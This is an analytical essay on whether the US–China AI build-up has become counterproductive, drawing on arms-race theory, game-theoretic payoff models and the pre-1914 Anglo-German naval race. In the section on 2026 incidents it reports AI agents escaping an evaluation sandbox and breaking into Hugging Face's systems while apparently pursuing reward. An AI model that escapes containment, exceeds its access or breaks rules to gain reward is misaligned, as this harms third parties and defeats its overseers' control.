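# Reversing an arms-race build-up in AI after it becomes counterproductive

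## What is an arms race, and what does the AI build-up consist of?

An arms race is a build-up by rivals in which each side's additions prompt the other to add more. The term comes from the study of navies, armies and nuclear arsenals. Politicians and executives now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). American and Chinese developers compete to train the most capable models, known as frontier models, and to secure the computing power (compute) needed to train them. Compute consists mostly of specialised chips in data centres, which developers use to train, study and run their models.

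People who want to reverse the build-up usually argue that it has become counterproductive, meaning that some available alternative would serve a participant's own aims better. Others think that the race is worth running, or that nobody can stop it. Both sides rely on comparisons with earlier arms races, but those comparisons are only partly valid.

### Fear of rivals and interests at home

Samuel Huntington's *Arms Races* (1958) defines an arms race as a "progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments" by two states or coalitions, arising from conflicting purposes or mutual fears. Much military growth falls outside this definition. A government may buy ships to help its industry or reduce unemployment, and Huntington gives the example of the United States Navy, which apparently grew in the 1880s and 1890s without regard to other navies. He also doubted the idea of a "general" race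 among many powers, which he thought was either not reciprocal or the sum of several two-sided rivalries.

Huntington listed thirteen arms races, the earliest starting in 1840. When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted his essay in 1987, its editors added their judgement of how each had ended. Of the twelve that were over by then, five had ended in war after about five years on average, three in arms control after about ten, and four had petered out after about twenty. The sample is tiny, and Huntington admitted that the dates are arguable. War also cuts a race short, which partly explains the five-year average. Still, most of the races on the list ended without war, and few of those ended quickly.

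States that want only safety can still end up racing. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Robert Jervis (1978) explained that many of the steps by which a state tries to make itself safer make other states less safe, and they respond. He cited a 1903 memorandum in which W. G. Nicholson, writing for the British army, considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain a defensive advantage if it alone built, while Russia would gain an offensive one if it alone did. If both built, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money to end up no better or worse off. Nicholson favoured building. Jervis noticed that he had left out the case in which neither side built, which would have kept both as secure as they were at no expense.

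Joining a race that grows out of such a dilemma may still be the right choice for a state. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Charles Glaser (2004) judges a build-up by whether it is the state's best way to achieve security and protect its other vital interests, given its situation. That situation includes whether the state wants to keep what it has or expand, its power relative to its rival, and how easy it is to defend. Distance, water and nuclear weapons make defense easier, according to a George Washington University account of his theory. Glaser considers arming rational when the situation calls for it, even if it provokes a war. He calls a build-up suboptimal when it fits the situation badly and so reduces the state's own security, which he attributes to domestic interests distorting policy.

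Glaser applied his analysis to the German navy and army before 1914, the Japanese and American navies between the world wars, and the American nuclear arsenal. Thomas Pankratz, who reviewed the article for the Austrian defence ministry, BMLV, reports the surprising result that nearly all of these states armed suboptimally. That result may be overstated, since the better option is easier to spot once the outcome is known. Pankratz objects instead that the analysis assumes great powers of similar standing and does not cover smaller states or organisations. This omission matters for AI because companies do much of the racing.

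The two kinds of arming call for different remedies. If a state's external situation justifies its build-up, cutting back on its own would leave it exposed, so it needs an agreement with its rival, some means of verification (checking that the rival keeps the agreement), or a change that makes defence easier. If domestic interests have inflated the build-up, the state would gain by trimming it whatever the rival does. The obstacle then is the coalition of firms, agencies, politicians and voters behind the programme, which somebody has to outvote, split or compensate. A government that mistakes the second case for the first will wait for a treaty it does not need, while one that makes the opposite mistake will disarm despite a real threat.

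Most actual races probably mix the two. Jervis remarked that states content with the existing order find it especially hard to cooperate when pressure from a military-industrial complex leads them to value arms for their own sake. Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985) compared unilateral action, tacit bargaining and negotiation as ways to de-escalate a race. They made separate comparisons for races with different motives and different sources of uncertainty, such as poor intelligence or deliberate bluffing.

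### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

Paul Scharre wrote in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that "there is no AI arms race." *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) restates his reasons: AI is a diffuse general-purpose technology rather than a countable weapon, military spending on it falls far short of the abnormal growth seen in real arms races, and the rivalry looks more like an ordinary security dilemma. Scharre still feared that the mere perception of a race would lead competitors to cut corners on testing. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) similarly argues that talk of a race helps create the insecurity it describes.

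The argument from growth rates looks weaker now, at least outside military budgets. According to Charles Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent 84% more on capital assets, such as chips, buildings and power supply, in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. But fast growth does not prove that rivals are reacting to each other. Huntington's test for that is whether each state consciously ties its own policy to the other's, and American officials plainly do. Lawfare quotes Vice President Vance's warning that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-mediated AI, and Defense Secretary Hegseth's view that military AI will be a race in which "speed wins". These statements are evidence only about the American side, and China may be modernising for its own reasons.

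The comparison also fits less well because firms compete as well as states. Mehran Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier companies in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China. Much of the competition is therefore within each country, and the American firms would still compete with one another if China dropped out. The military also does not control demand. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) contrasts AI, where the US defence department has to compete with private buyers, with stealth, nuclear power and satellite positioning, where it was typically the only or the main customer. Cancelling government orders would end most weapons programmes, but most of the AI build-up would continue.

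Unlike battleships, AI also earns money. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* stresses that profit drives the innovation, that the leading companies are not building weapons, and that revenue and market share are the most reliable measures of their success. *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), estimates that a 100-megawatt data centre filled with recent Nvidia chips brings in nearly $200 million a month as it reaches full capacity, at current prices and rates of use. A settlement between governments would therefore remove only one of the motives for building AI. A fall in expected profits could also slow the build-up, a check that naval build-ups did not have.

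Know-how also spreads quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to cyclists riding in the leader's slipstream. One channel is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Other channels include published research, theft, and buying training data months later at a fraction of the original price. The article relies on an estimate by IFP, a think tank, that the American advantage in compute alone should give a lead of about 13 months and that distillation cuts that lead by about six and a half months. ChinaTalk concedes that the evidence for the second figure is thin, but open releases also suggest that know-how spreads quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best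 closed ones by an average of four months.

A last difference, which affects any agreement, is how easily inspectors can tell military from civilian technology. They can tell a warship from a merchant ship, but *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that military and civilian uses of AI are hard to tell apart and that both will spread throughout society. It concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but says states could have reason to cooperate over the narrower race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

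### The parts of the build-up

The AI build-up consists of existing capacity and the continuing spending that adds to it. By Fitzgerald's count, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, gives $207 billion, up from $113 billion a year earlier. The companies' own guidance for 2026 totals $720–740 billion: about $220 billion from Amazon, $195–205 billion from Google, $170 billion from Microsoft and $135–145 billion from Meta. Not all of this is for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put worldwide spending on data centres, by companies and governments, at almost $1 trillion for the year. Bank of America thinks the largest data-centre operators could spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big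 tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

Most of the money is spent on chips and the equipment around them. By December 2025, a single OpenAI site in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that the United States hosted around 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025 and the European Union less than 5%, and that Google holds roughly a quarter of the global total. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese counterparts, according to an estimate used by ChinaTalk, even counting what the Chinese firms rent abroad.

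Chips need buildings and electricity, and an American data centre takes about 24 months on average to get from approval to running chips, so at any moment a great deal of capacity is already on its way. In the Carnegie model, each year of delay costs a 100-megawatt site roughly $550 million, more than the $441 million cost of doubling its electricity price. This explains why builders will pay heavily for speed. The Carnegie study calls the model's conclusions tentative. It favours a build-up led by democracies, but the finding that delay costs more than doubled power prices does not depend on that preference.

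China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Zilan Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that this is not the decisive advantage commentators often take it to be, because industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity and spare power cannot replace the advanced chips and memory that Chinese developers lack. Her figures suggest that China is also at a disadvantage in staff. At the end of 2025 DeepSeek, the best known of the Chinese developers, had a twentieth as many staff as the American firm Anthropic, and Chinese firms pay roughly an eighth of American salaries. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

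The build-up produces models and the algorithms for making them. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and copying it costs almost nothing compared with making it. The algorithms change fast. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pre-training, the first pass over a huge body of mostly internet text, took 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute in early 2024 and would fall to a projected 7% by late 2026. Post-training, the later refinement on specialised data and tasks, would rise from about 5% to a projected 55% over the same period. A limit designed around pre-training in 2024 would now miss most of the companies' compute use.

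Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half months. The true gap may be wider, because Epoch AI dates models by public release and American firms often hold back their best models; ChinaTalk adds two months for this. Sayem Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expects the gap to grow to as much as nine months as the United States tightens export controls and developers crack down on distillation.

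Other reports describe near parity. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) cites a 2.7% gap from Stanford University's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3%, the lowest on record. These percentages need not conflict with estimates of the gap in months, since a few points on a test can take months of work to gain. But estimates in months are more useful for judging how long a leader could slow down without losing its lead.

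### Slower growth, a halt and a reduction

"Reversing" a build-up can mean slower growth, a halt to additions, or a reduction of what already exists.

Under slower growth, capacity keeps rising, but less quickly. One example is pacing, in which developers deliberately slow gains in AI capability, without necessarily stopping them, so that safety work can keep up. Spending figures can obscure this growth. If the four companies spent as much in 2027 as in 2026, headlines would report that the boom had stalled, even though the companies would have added another $700 billion or more in assets.

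In a halt, rivals stop adding arms but keep those they have. James Fearon's *Arming and Arms Races* (2011) shows how they might reach one without a treaty. In its simplest model, two equal states decide each period whether to build one more unit of arms and whether to attack. An attacker wins if it has at least *m* times as many arms as the defender, so a higher *m* favours defence. If conquest is tempting enough and both states are patient, they build until neither could win by adding one unit while the other added none. With *a* units each, that requires *a* + 1 < *ma*, so they stop at the smallest whole number above 1/(*m* − 1). They stop at three units each when *m* is 1.5 and at eleven when it is 1.1, but never stop when it is exactly 1. The model applies only loosely to AI. Chips wear out, unlike the arms in the model, so a halt that also barred replacements would slowly become a reduction.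 Better algorithms also get more from the same chips, so capability could keep rising after the last data centre opened.

In a reduction, owners remove existing capacity by shutting down or dismantling chips, closing data centres, or withdrawing models from use. This is the nearest equivalent to scrapping a fleet, but it can only be partial, because a developer that has released a model's weights cannot recall the copies, and the researchers who trained the model still know how they did it.

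## When does racing in AI defeat its own purpose?

Developers can hurry whether or not their race is counterproductive. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) accepts that they say they are racing and that they fear the other side will get there first, but argues that going fast is not clearly good for them, even on selfish grounds.

A race can defeat its own purpose in three ways: rivals catch up and nobody gains a lasting advantage, the race increases a danger that the winner also faces, or it costs more than the lead is worth. The evidence on AI is different for each.

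The American lead of several months is worth far more if it brings dominance. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that it would. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the most competent people in every cognitive field, and suspect that a country would have to be many steps ahead, not one, to dominate its rivals. The rivals could keep the gap small through theft, distillation or sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that this is not conclusive. Developers may improve their security, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors that then do the same, could quickly widen a small lead.

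AI differs most from battleships on the test of shared danger, because battleships did not threaten the countries that launched them. Many researchers fear that developers could lose control of a superintelligence, which might then threaten them. If they are right, each racer adds to a risk that both sides bear, and winning would not protect the winner. People disagree most about how large this risk is.

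AI earns revenue, so heavy spending does not by itself show that the race has failed. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that winning would create a political danger at home, because the few people in control of a superintelligence able to defeat foreign armies would also have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens. That advantage would make a coup far more likely to succeed. Winning could therefore end the liberal democracy that an American government had raced to protect.

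Firms can also end up in a race that is bad for all of them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed and makes catastrophe more likely if AGI arrives. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, the expected payoff from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for them, yet they still race. This result is theoretical and does not establish whether today's industry has passed that level, but it shows that firms can keep racing without being mistaken about the danger.

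### A worked example

Suppose two rivals each choose whether to race or show restraint. A winner gains 100 and a loser loses 50, while mutual restraint gives each side 50. Each racer adds a 10% chance of a catastrophe in which each side loses *L*. A lone racer wins unless a catastrophe occurs, and two racers are equally likely to win.

The lone racer can then expect 0.9 × 100 − 0.1*L*, or 90 − 0.1*L*. Its restrained rival can expect −45 − 0.1*L*. If both race, they have an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe. If they avoid it, each side gets 25 on average (midway between 100 and −50), so each can expect 20 − 0.2*L* overall. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how much depends on *L*.

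| *L* | Both restrain | Race alone | Restrain alone | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 70 | −65 | −20 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 600 | 50 | 30 | −105 | −100 | Assurance game |
| 800 | 50 | 10 | −125 | −140 | Restraint is always better |

When *L* is 200, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 70 instead of 50 if its rival holds back, and −20 instead of −65 if its rival races. Both therefore race and get −20, although both could have had 50. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a 1950s thought experiment from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. As RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) recounts, two captured partners in crime must each decide whether to betray the other in the hope of going free, or to stay silent. Each does better by betraying, but both would do better if both stayed silent.

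When *L* is 600, racing against a restrained rival yields only 30, so neither side wants to race alone. But restraint against a racing rival yields −105, slightly worse than the −100 from racing too. Each side therefore wants to do what the other does. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side will restrain itself if it is sure enough that the other will. It is also called the trust dilemma or the stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together, and any hunter who doubts the others goes after a hare instead.

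Restraint can be the better choice for a side even if it is not certain that its rival will also restrain itself. At *L* = 600, it is the better choice if the side sees more than a 20% chance that its rival will do so. At *L* = 450, which is also an assurance game, the side would need to see more than an 80% chance.

When *L* is 800, restraint is better whatever the rival does, so a side would gain by stopping even without an agreement. It would still much prefer its rival to stop too.

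The game changes at *L* = 400 and again at *L* = 650, so two officials who disagree only about *L* can recommend opposite policies without either reasoning incorrectly. One may expect the rival to cheat on any agreement it can get away with breaking, while the other thinks the rival needs reassurance. Disagreement about the likelihood of catastrophe has the same effect. At *L* = 600, cutting each racer's contribution to that likelihood from 10% to 5% raises the payoff from racing alone to 65 and turns the assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

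The two rivals may also disagree about *L*, and one government with a low estimate is enough to keep both racing. A government that puts *L* at 200 will race regardless of what its rival does. A rival that puts it at 600 will then race as well, although it expects to end up with −100 instead of 50.

The example also shows why two sides can be unable to leave a race that is bad for both. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual restraint is possible only if something can hold both sides to it. Glaser draws a similar distinction between arming that a state's situation justifies and arming that the state would benefit from cutting unilaterally.

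### Have the racers misread the game?

Several recent papers argue that governments treat the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma when it is an assurance game. *The Manhattan Trap* reaches this conclusion from the assumptions of those who want to race, namely that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their survival first. If so, the paper argues, a rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. AI would also have to improve extremely fast around the time it became superintelligent to give such an advantage, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it.

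Even with secrecy, the leader risks losing its lead or provoking a war. Rivals keep pace if their spies can steal the leader's work, and have more reason to use force if they cannot. The leader could avoid a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, did not know how far the project had got, or thought they might win. But rivals who did not understand the stakes would not be racing, and rivals who thought they might win would be close enough behind to remove the leader's margin for safety.

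The paper illustrates the result with payoffs of 10 for each side if both hold back, 1 for each if both race, and, if only one races, 2 for the racer and 0 for the other. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so even quite imperfect verification would be enough. But the paper assumes these payoffs rather than deriving them, and it takes no position on how likely loss of control is. In another example, the decision depends heavily on beliefs about the rival. The United States will race if it sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not, and regards Chinese dominance as no better than loss of control.

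Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the assurance game by adjusting a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, racing alone 4, mutual racing 2 and restraint alone 0. They cut mutual racing to 1 because of its dangers, which include AI takeover, misuse, preventive war and the gradual transfer of power to machines. They cut racing alone to 3 because dominance is doubtful, and raise mutual restraint to 5 because cooperation would reduce the dangers and bring benefits of its own. They warn readers not to place much weight on the exact numbers. The result still depends heavily on the increase for mutual restraint, because without it a state facing a restrained rival would do equally well by racing or holding back.

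One of their adjustments also seems incomplete. If the winner is unlikely to dominate, a state that holds back alone has less to fear, yet they leave its payoff at 0. Raising it above 1 would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did, so in this respect they understate their case. Doubt that the winner would dominate also weakens *The Manhattan Trap*, whose war scenario depends on rivals expecting a decisive advantage, so the arguments cannot simply be added together.

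*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists the dangers as losing the race, starting a war and losing control of AI. It is more doubtful than *The Manhattan Trap* that a race would lead to preventive war. Leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China attacking another nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. That could change if one side's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly. War may also start for other reasons. AI is harder to count than missiles, so each side could overestimate its own strength, and competition over AI would add to tension about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

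Rendall and colleagues also question whether China is racing to superintelligence. They find no sign of the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its restrictions on chip exports. If they are right, an American sprint to superintelligence could create the competitor it was meant to beat. But they judge China's intentions mainly by what it says and does in public, which would look much the same if it had a secret programme.

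### A model of a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal model in which two states each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If there is a catastrophe, each state loses *C*. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

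If two states both race or both pause, a state with a lead of Δ wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where σ is technological uncertainty. The higher σ is, the less a lead affects the outcome. Racing while the other state pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ).

For equal rivals in a winner-takes-all contest (*W* = 1) with σ = 0.1, the formulas give much the same three games as the worked example. Both states race if *C* is below about 1.6, meaning that a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable, and which one occurs depends on trust. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does. Reducing *W* to 0.7 lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9, while raising σ to 0.2 instead lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2. Restraint is therefore easier when losing is bearable and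 when a sprint is less likely to decide the contest.

When rivals are unequal, a fourth outcome is possible, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both sides make the same choice, this outcome occurs when *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6 (with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1). The leader is confident enough to pause, but the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing. This is a reason to doubt that the American lead would make a one-sided slowdown safe.

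The "pause" in this model is closer to careful development than to a moratorium. A state that pauses still competes, and it wins about 18% of the time against an equal rival that races. If both pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, and does so safely. The model therefore has little bearing on an agreement under which nobody builds it. The 15% figure also favors pausing, because Roussel and colleagues take it from surveys about the dangers of advanced AI in general and then assume that pausing removes all of that risk.

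Rendall and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see catastrophe as worse than they previously did, which would make a moratorium more likely. They cite expert statements, a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is shown to be safe and controllable, and a declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. This evidence shows growing concern among researchers and the public, but the American government has since moved the other way. Rendall and colleagues report that the Trump administration seeks "global AI dominance" and has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would have the right goals.

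*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that adding catastrophic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. The agreement among these papers is weaker support than it looks. Leonard Dung is an author of three of them. The moratorium model is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. More importantly, restraint will be the better strategy in any model of this kind once the modellers assume that catastrophe is likely and harmful enough.

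### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would give a decisive economic and military advantage and that the free world's survival was at stake. Someone who agrees with him would put the harm from losing the race far above the 50 in the worked example. If it is 500 and *L* is 600, the example remains an assurance game, but a side should hold back only if it is more than 92% sure that its rival will too, up from 20%. Few governments would trust a rival that much. This is probably the best argument for racing, because it applies even if one takes the risk of catastrophe seriously.

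Beliefs about the benefits of winning an AI race seem to affect policy. RAND ran exercises in which participants had to advise the American government after the hypothetical development of an AGI. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that participants who thought AGI gave the first mover an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

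Aschenbrenner also argued that a healthy lead would make AI safer, because the leader could use part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes America could reach superintelligence without provoking a war and would choose to use its lead for safety. The second assumption is more doubtful, since the fear that justifies building a lead also discourages anyone from giving it up. His argument supports having a lead and then slowing down, rather than racing all the way.

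Others stress that AGI might speed up economic growth, cure diseases and counteract ageing, and that delay would postpone these benefits. If waiting lowered each side's payoff by 25 in the worked example, mutual restraint would be worth 25 instead of 50. Racing alone would then be worth more than mutual restraint even at *L* = 600, and the prisoner's dilemma would return. If there were no risk of catastrophe, two racers could expect 25 each, so the race would be worth running for anyone who valued mutual restraint at less than that.

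Advocates of racing add that safety researchers need advanced models to study and to help them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have only half as long to work with each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. Tests for dangerous abilities are also of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails them. Both replies seem right, but they support slowing development rather than halting it completely, because a halt would deprive researchers of better models.

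Some question whether AI poses a catastrophic risk. James Fearon, whose model of arming gave the conditions for a halt without a treaty, has asked how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, which is true but does not show that the threat is probable. They also quote Rose Hadshar, who thought, in a 2023 review of the evidence, that it was hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Fearon also argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from a superintelligence. If he is right, there is less reason to fear losing the race, and so less reason to race.

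The remaining argument is that the rival will race anyway. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objected to a moratorium by pointing to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The plan shows that a pause agreed in Washington would not stop every competitor, though one company's plan does not show that the Chinese state is racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival were certain to race, because they consider such certainty unrealistic. In the worked example, that certainty would make racing the better choice at any *L* below 650.

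Governments can also reduce the harm they would suffer from losing. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win or to slow progress. If these measures reduced the harm from losing from 50 to zero, restraint would become the better choice at *L* = 600 whatever the rival did. At *L* = 200 racing would still be the better choice, so the measures would not help a government that thinks a catastrophe is unlikely or would do less damage.

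### What the 2026 incidents show about racing

In July 2026 AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation in which OpenAI had meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation scored them. Rendall and colleagues cite METR's findings and reports by OpenAI and the British government's AI Security Institute as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward.

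The immediate failure was in containment. Blaming racing as well would require evidence that competition had weakened the containment, for example that OpenAI had skipped checks to meet a release date, or that developers under less pressure suffer fewer breaches. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give a reason to suspect a connection, since firms in their model take resources from safety to gain speed, but they do not study these events. OpenAI's later pauses suggest that it found its safeguards inadequate, but do not show that haste was the cause. A developer with no rivals would also have to test whether its models could break into computers, and could isolate them badly.

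The incidents are therefore better evidence that capable agents are hard to contain than that racing makes them more dangerous. Difficulty containing agents is still a reason to estimate a higher chance of catastrophe, which affects the choice between racing and restraint. But if an unhurried laboratory could have suffered the same breach, slower development would carry some of the same risk, and better isolation might prevent more harm than slowing down.

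## Why did Germany keep building battleships after it had lost the naval race?

In May 1909 Alfred von Tirpitz, the admiral who ran Germany's naval build-up, all but admitted in private that Britain had won the race. Germany had by then started work on ten modern capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that formed the core of a fleet, and it went on to start 16 more. This does not fit a simple model of a race, in which each state is a single decision-maker that stops building once stopping is the better option.

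### Tirpitz's plan

Tirpitz took charge of the Imperial Naval Office in 1897. He persuaded the Reichstag, the German parliament, to pass a Navy Law in 1898 that set the fleet at 19 battleships, and another in 1900 that doubled the number to 38. He hoped the fleet would make Britain treat Germany as an equal world power without a war.

Under Tirpitz's risk theory, the German fleet did not have to match the British fleet to put pressure on Britain. It had to be strong enough that even for an adversary with the greatest sea power, a war "would involve such dangers as to imperil his own position in the world" (quoted in Bellin 2023, *Lessons from the Anglo-German Arms Race for the United States Navy*). Britain might win, but it would lose so many ships that France or Russia could challenge what remained, so it would prefer to make concessions over colonies and trade. Tirpitz also expected ships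 to attract allies. As early as 1896, in *The Fleet and Anglo-German Relations*, he complained that German politicians did not see how often the value of an alliance with Germany rested on its navy.

Naval strategists of the time commonly believed that a fleet two-thirds the size of its opponent had an even chance of winning. A draft memo of February 1900, published by German History in Documents and Images as *The "Risk Fleet"*, calculated that the new law would raise the German battle fleet from one-third of Britain's strength to two-thirds. The memo argued that Britain could not keep pace because it had so many ageing ships to replace and struggled to recruit sailors, and that better training would make up for Germany's remaining disadvantage in tonnage.

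While it was still being built, the German fleet would be strong enough to alarm Britain but too weak to deter it. Tirpitz therefore asked for ships in stages, stayed vague about his final goal and opposed any negotiation before the building programme was complete.

The plan assumed that Britain would remain at odds with France and Russia and would not build much faster in response. To keep the German fleet below two-thirds the size of its own, Britain only had to build slightly more than three ships for every two German ones. The memo assumed that replacement needs and manpower would determine how many ships Britain built, and so left out the arms-race dynamic in which Britain would build more because Germany did.

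### How the plan failed

The diplomatic assumption failed first. Britain settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, and Japan destroyed most of Russia's sea power in between. According to Bellin, the German fleet encouraged Britain to make these settlements. The fleet was probably not the main reason, since 1914-1918-online, an encyclopaedia of the First World War, finds that other threats and commitments shaped British naval policy until well after 1906.

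In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so powerful that it made all earlier ones obsolete. This wiped out Britain's large lead in older ships and gave Germany a chance to catch up. But the new ships, which became known as dreadnoughts, were more expensive, and Germany had to enlarge the canal between the Baltic and the North Sea before they could use it. Tirpitz's 1906 amendment to the Navy Law added six large cruisers, and the Reichstag also voted money for dreadnoughts.

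Tirpitz's 1908 amendment cut the service life of a battleship from 25 years to 20, so that replacements came sooner. Germany would start four capital ships a year instead of three until 1911, and then two a year until 1917. The amendment also turned 20 planned cruisers into battlecruisers, which raised the planned number of capital ships from 38 to 58 (Sondhaus, *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910*). Tirpitz (1920) was therefore misleading when he insisted in his memoirs, in *England and the German Fleet*, that the amendment did not increase the number of ships at all.

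Britain, meanwhile, cut its new capital ships from four a year to three and then to two after the Liberals, who wanted to spend more on social programmes, came to power in December 1905. Germany did not follow, but this is only weak evidence against one-sided restraint, because the Liberals acted mainly to save money and Britain led by nine modern ships to four at the time. They reversed course in 1909. The table, compiled from Sondhaus's list of ships, shows how many capital ships each country started under each year's programme.

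| Programme year | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 1905–06 | 4 | 0 |
| 1906–07 | 3 | 2 |
| 1907–08 | 3 | 3 |
| 1908–09 | 2 | 4 |
| 1909–10 | 10 | 4 |
| 1910–11 | 5 | 4 |
| 1911–12 | 5 | 4 |
| 1912–13 | 5 | 2 |
| 1913–14 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 42 | 26 |

The British figure for 1909–10 includes two ships that Australia and New Zealand paid for. The German figures leave out the *Blücher*, a hybrid that the Germans did not count as a modern ship. 1914-1918-online, which uses a slightly different count, lists 45 British and 26 German ships built or under construction when war began. The German total was 58% of the British total, even before counting Britain's many older battleships.

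Germany spent less on its navy than Britain but had more trouble paying for it. The British naval budget rose from £34.3 million in 1907–08 to a projected £40 million or more in 1910–11. The German budget jumped from £13.9 million to £17 million in a single year, 1908–09. Between 1906 and 1909 it grew by 62%, from 259 million to 419 million marks (about £20 million). The imperial government had no income tax to cover this and relied on tariffs, indirect taxes, contributions from the German states, and loans.

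### The British scare of 1909

British ministers decided to build so many ships partly because they overestimated Germany. By January 1909 they suspected Tirpitz of secretly starting ships ahead of schedule, which he could do because the Navy Law guaranteed the money. Krupp, Germany's leading maker of guns and armour, had expanded its works, and the German government was buying unusual amounts of nickel, which gunmakers needed.

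In March the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, based his case in parliament on Germany having 17 capital ships by the spring of 1912. Arthur Balfour, who led the opposition, assumed 21. Tirpitz told a Reichstag committee that there would be 13, and not until late 1912. Germany had nine in service that spring, according to Sondhaus's completion dates. Sondhaus also finds that Germany started only one ship early, by a month.

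Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, had proposed that each country let the other's naval attaché inspect its shipyards. This would have shown the British that they were wrong about the number of ships. The Germans refused because Tirpitz wanted to hide the size and quality of his latest designs, and an inspector counting the ships would also have seen how they were built. Germany therefore rejected the easiest way of settling the dispute to protect a secret that was unrelated to it.

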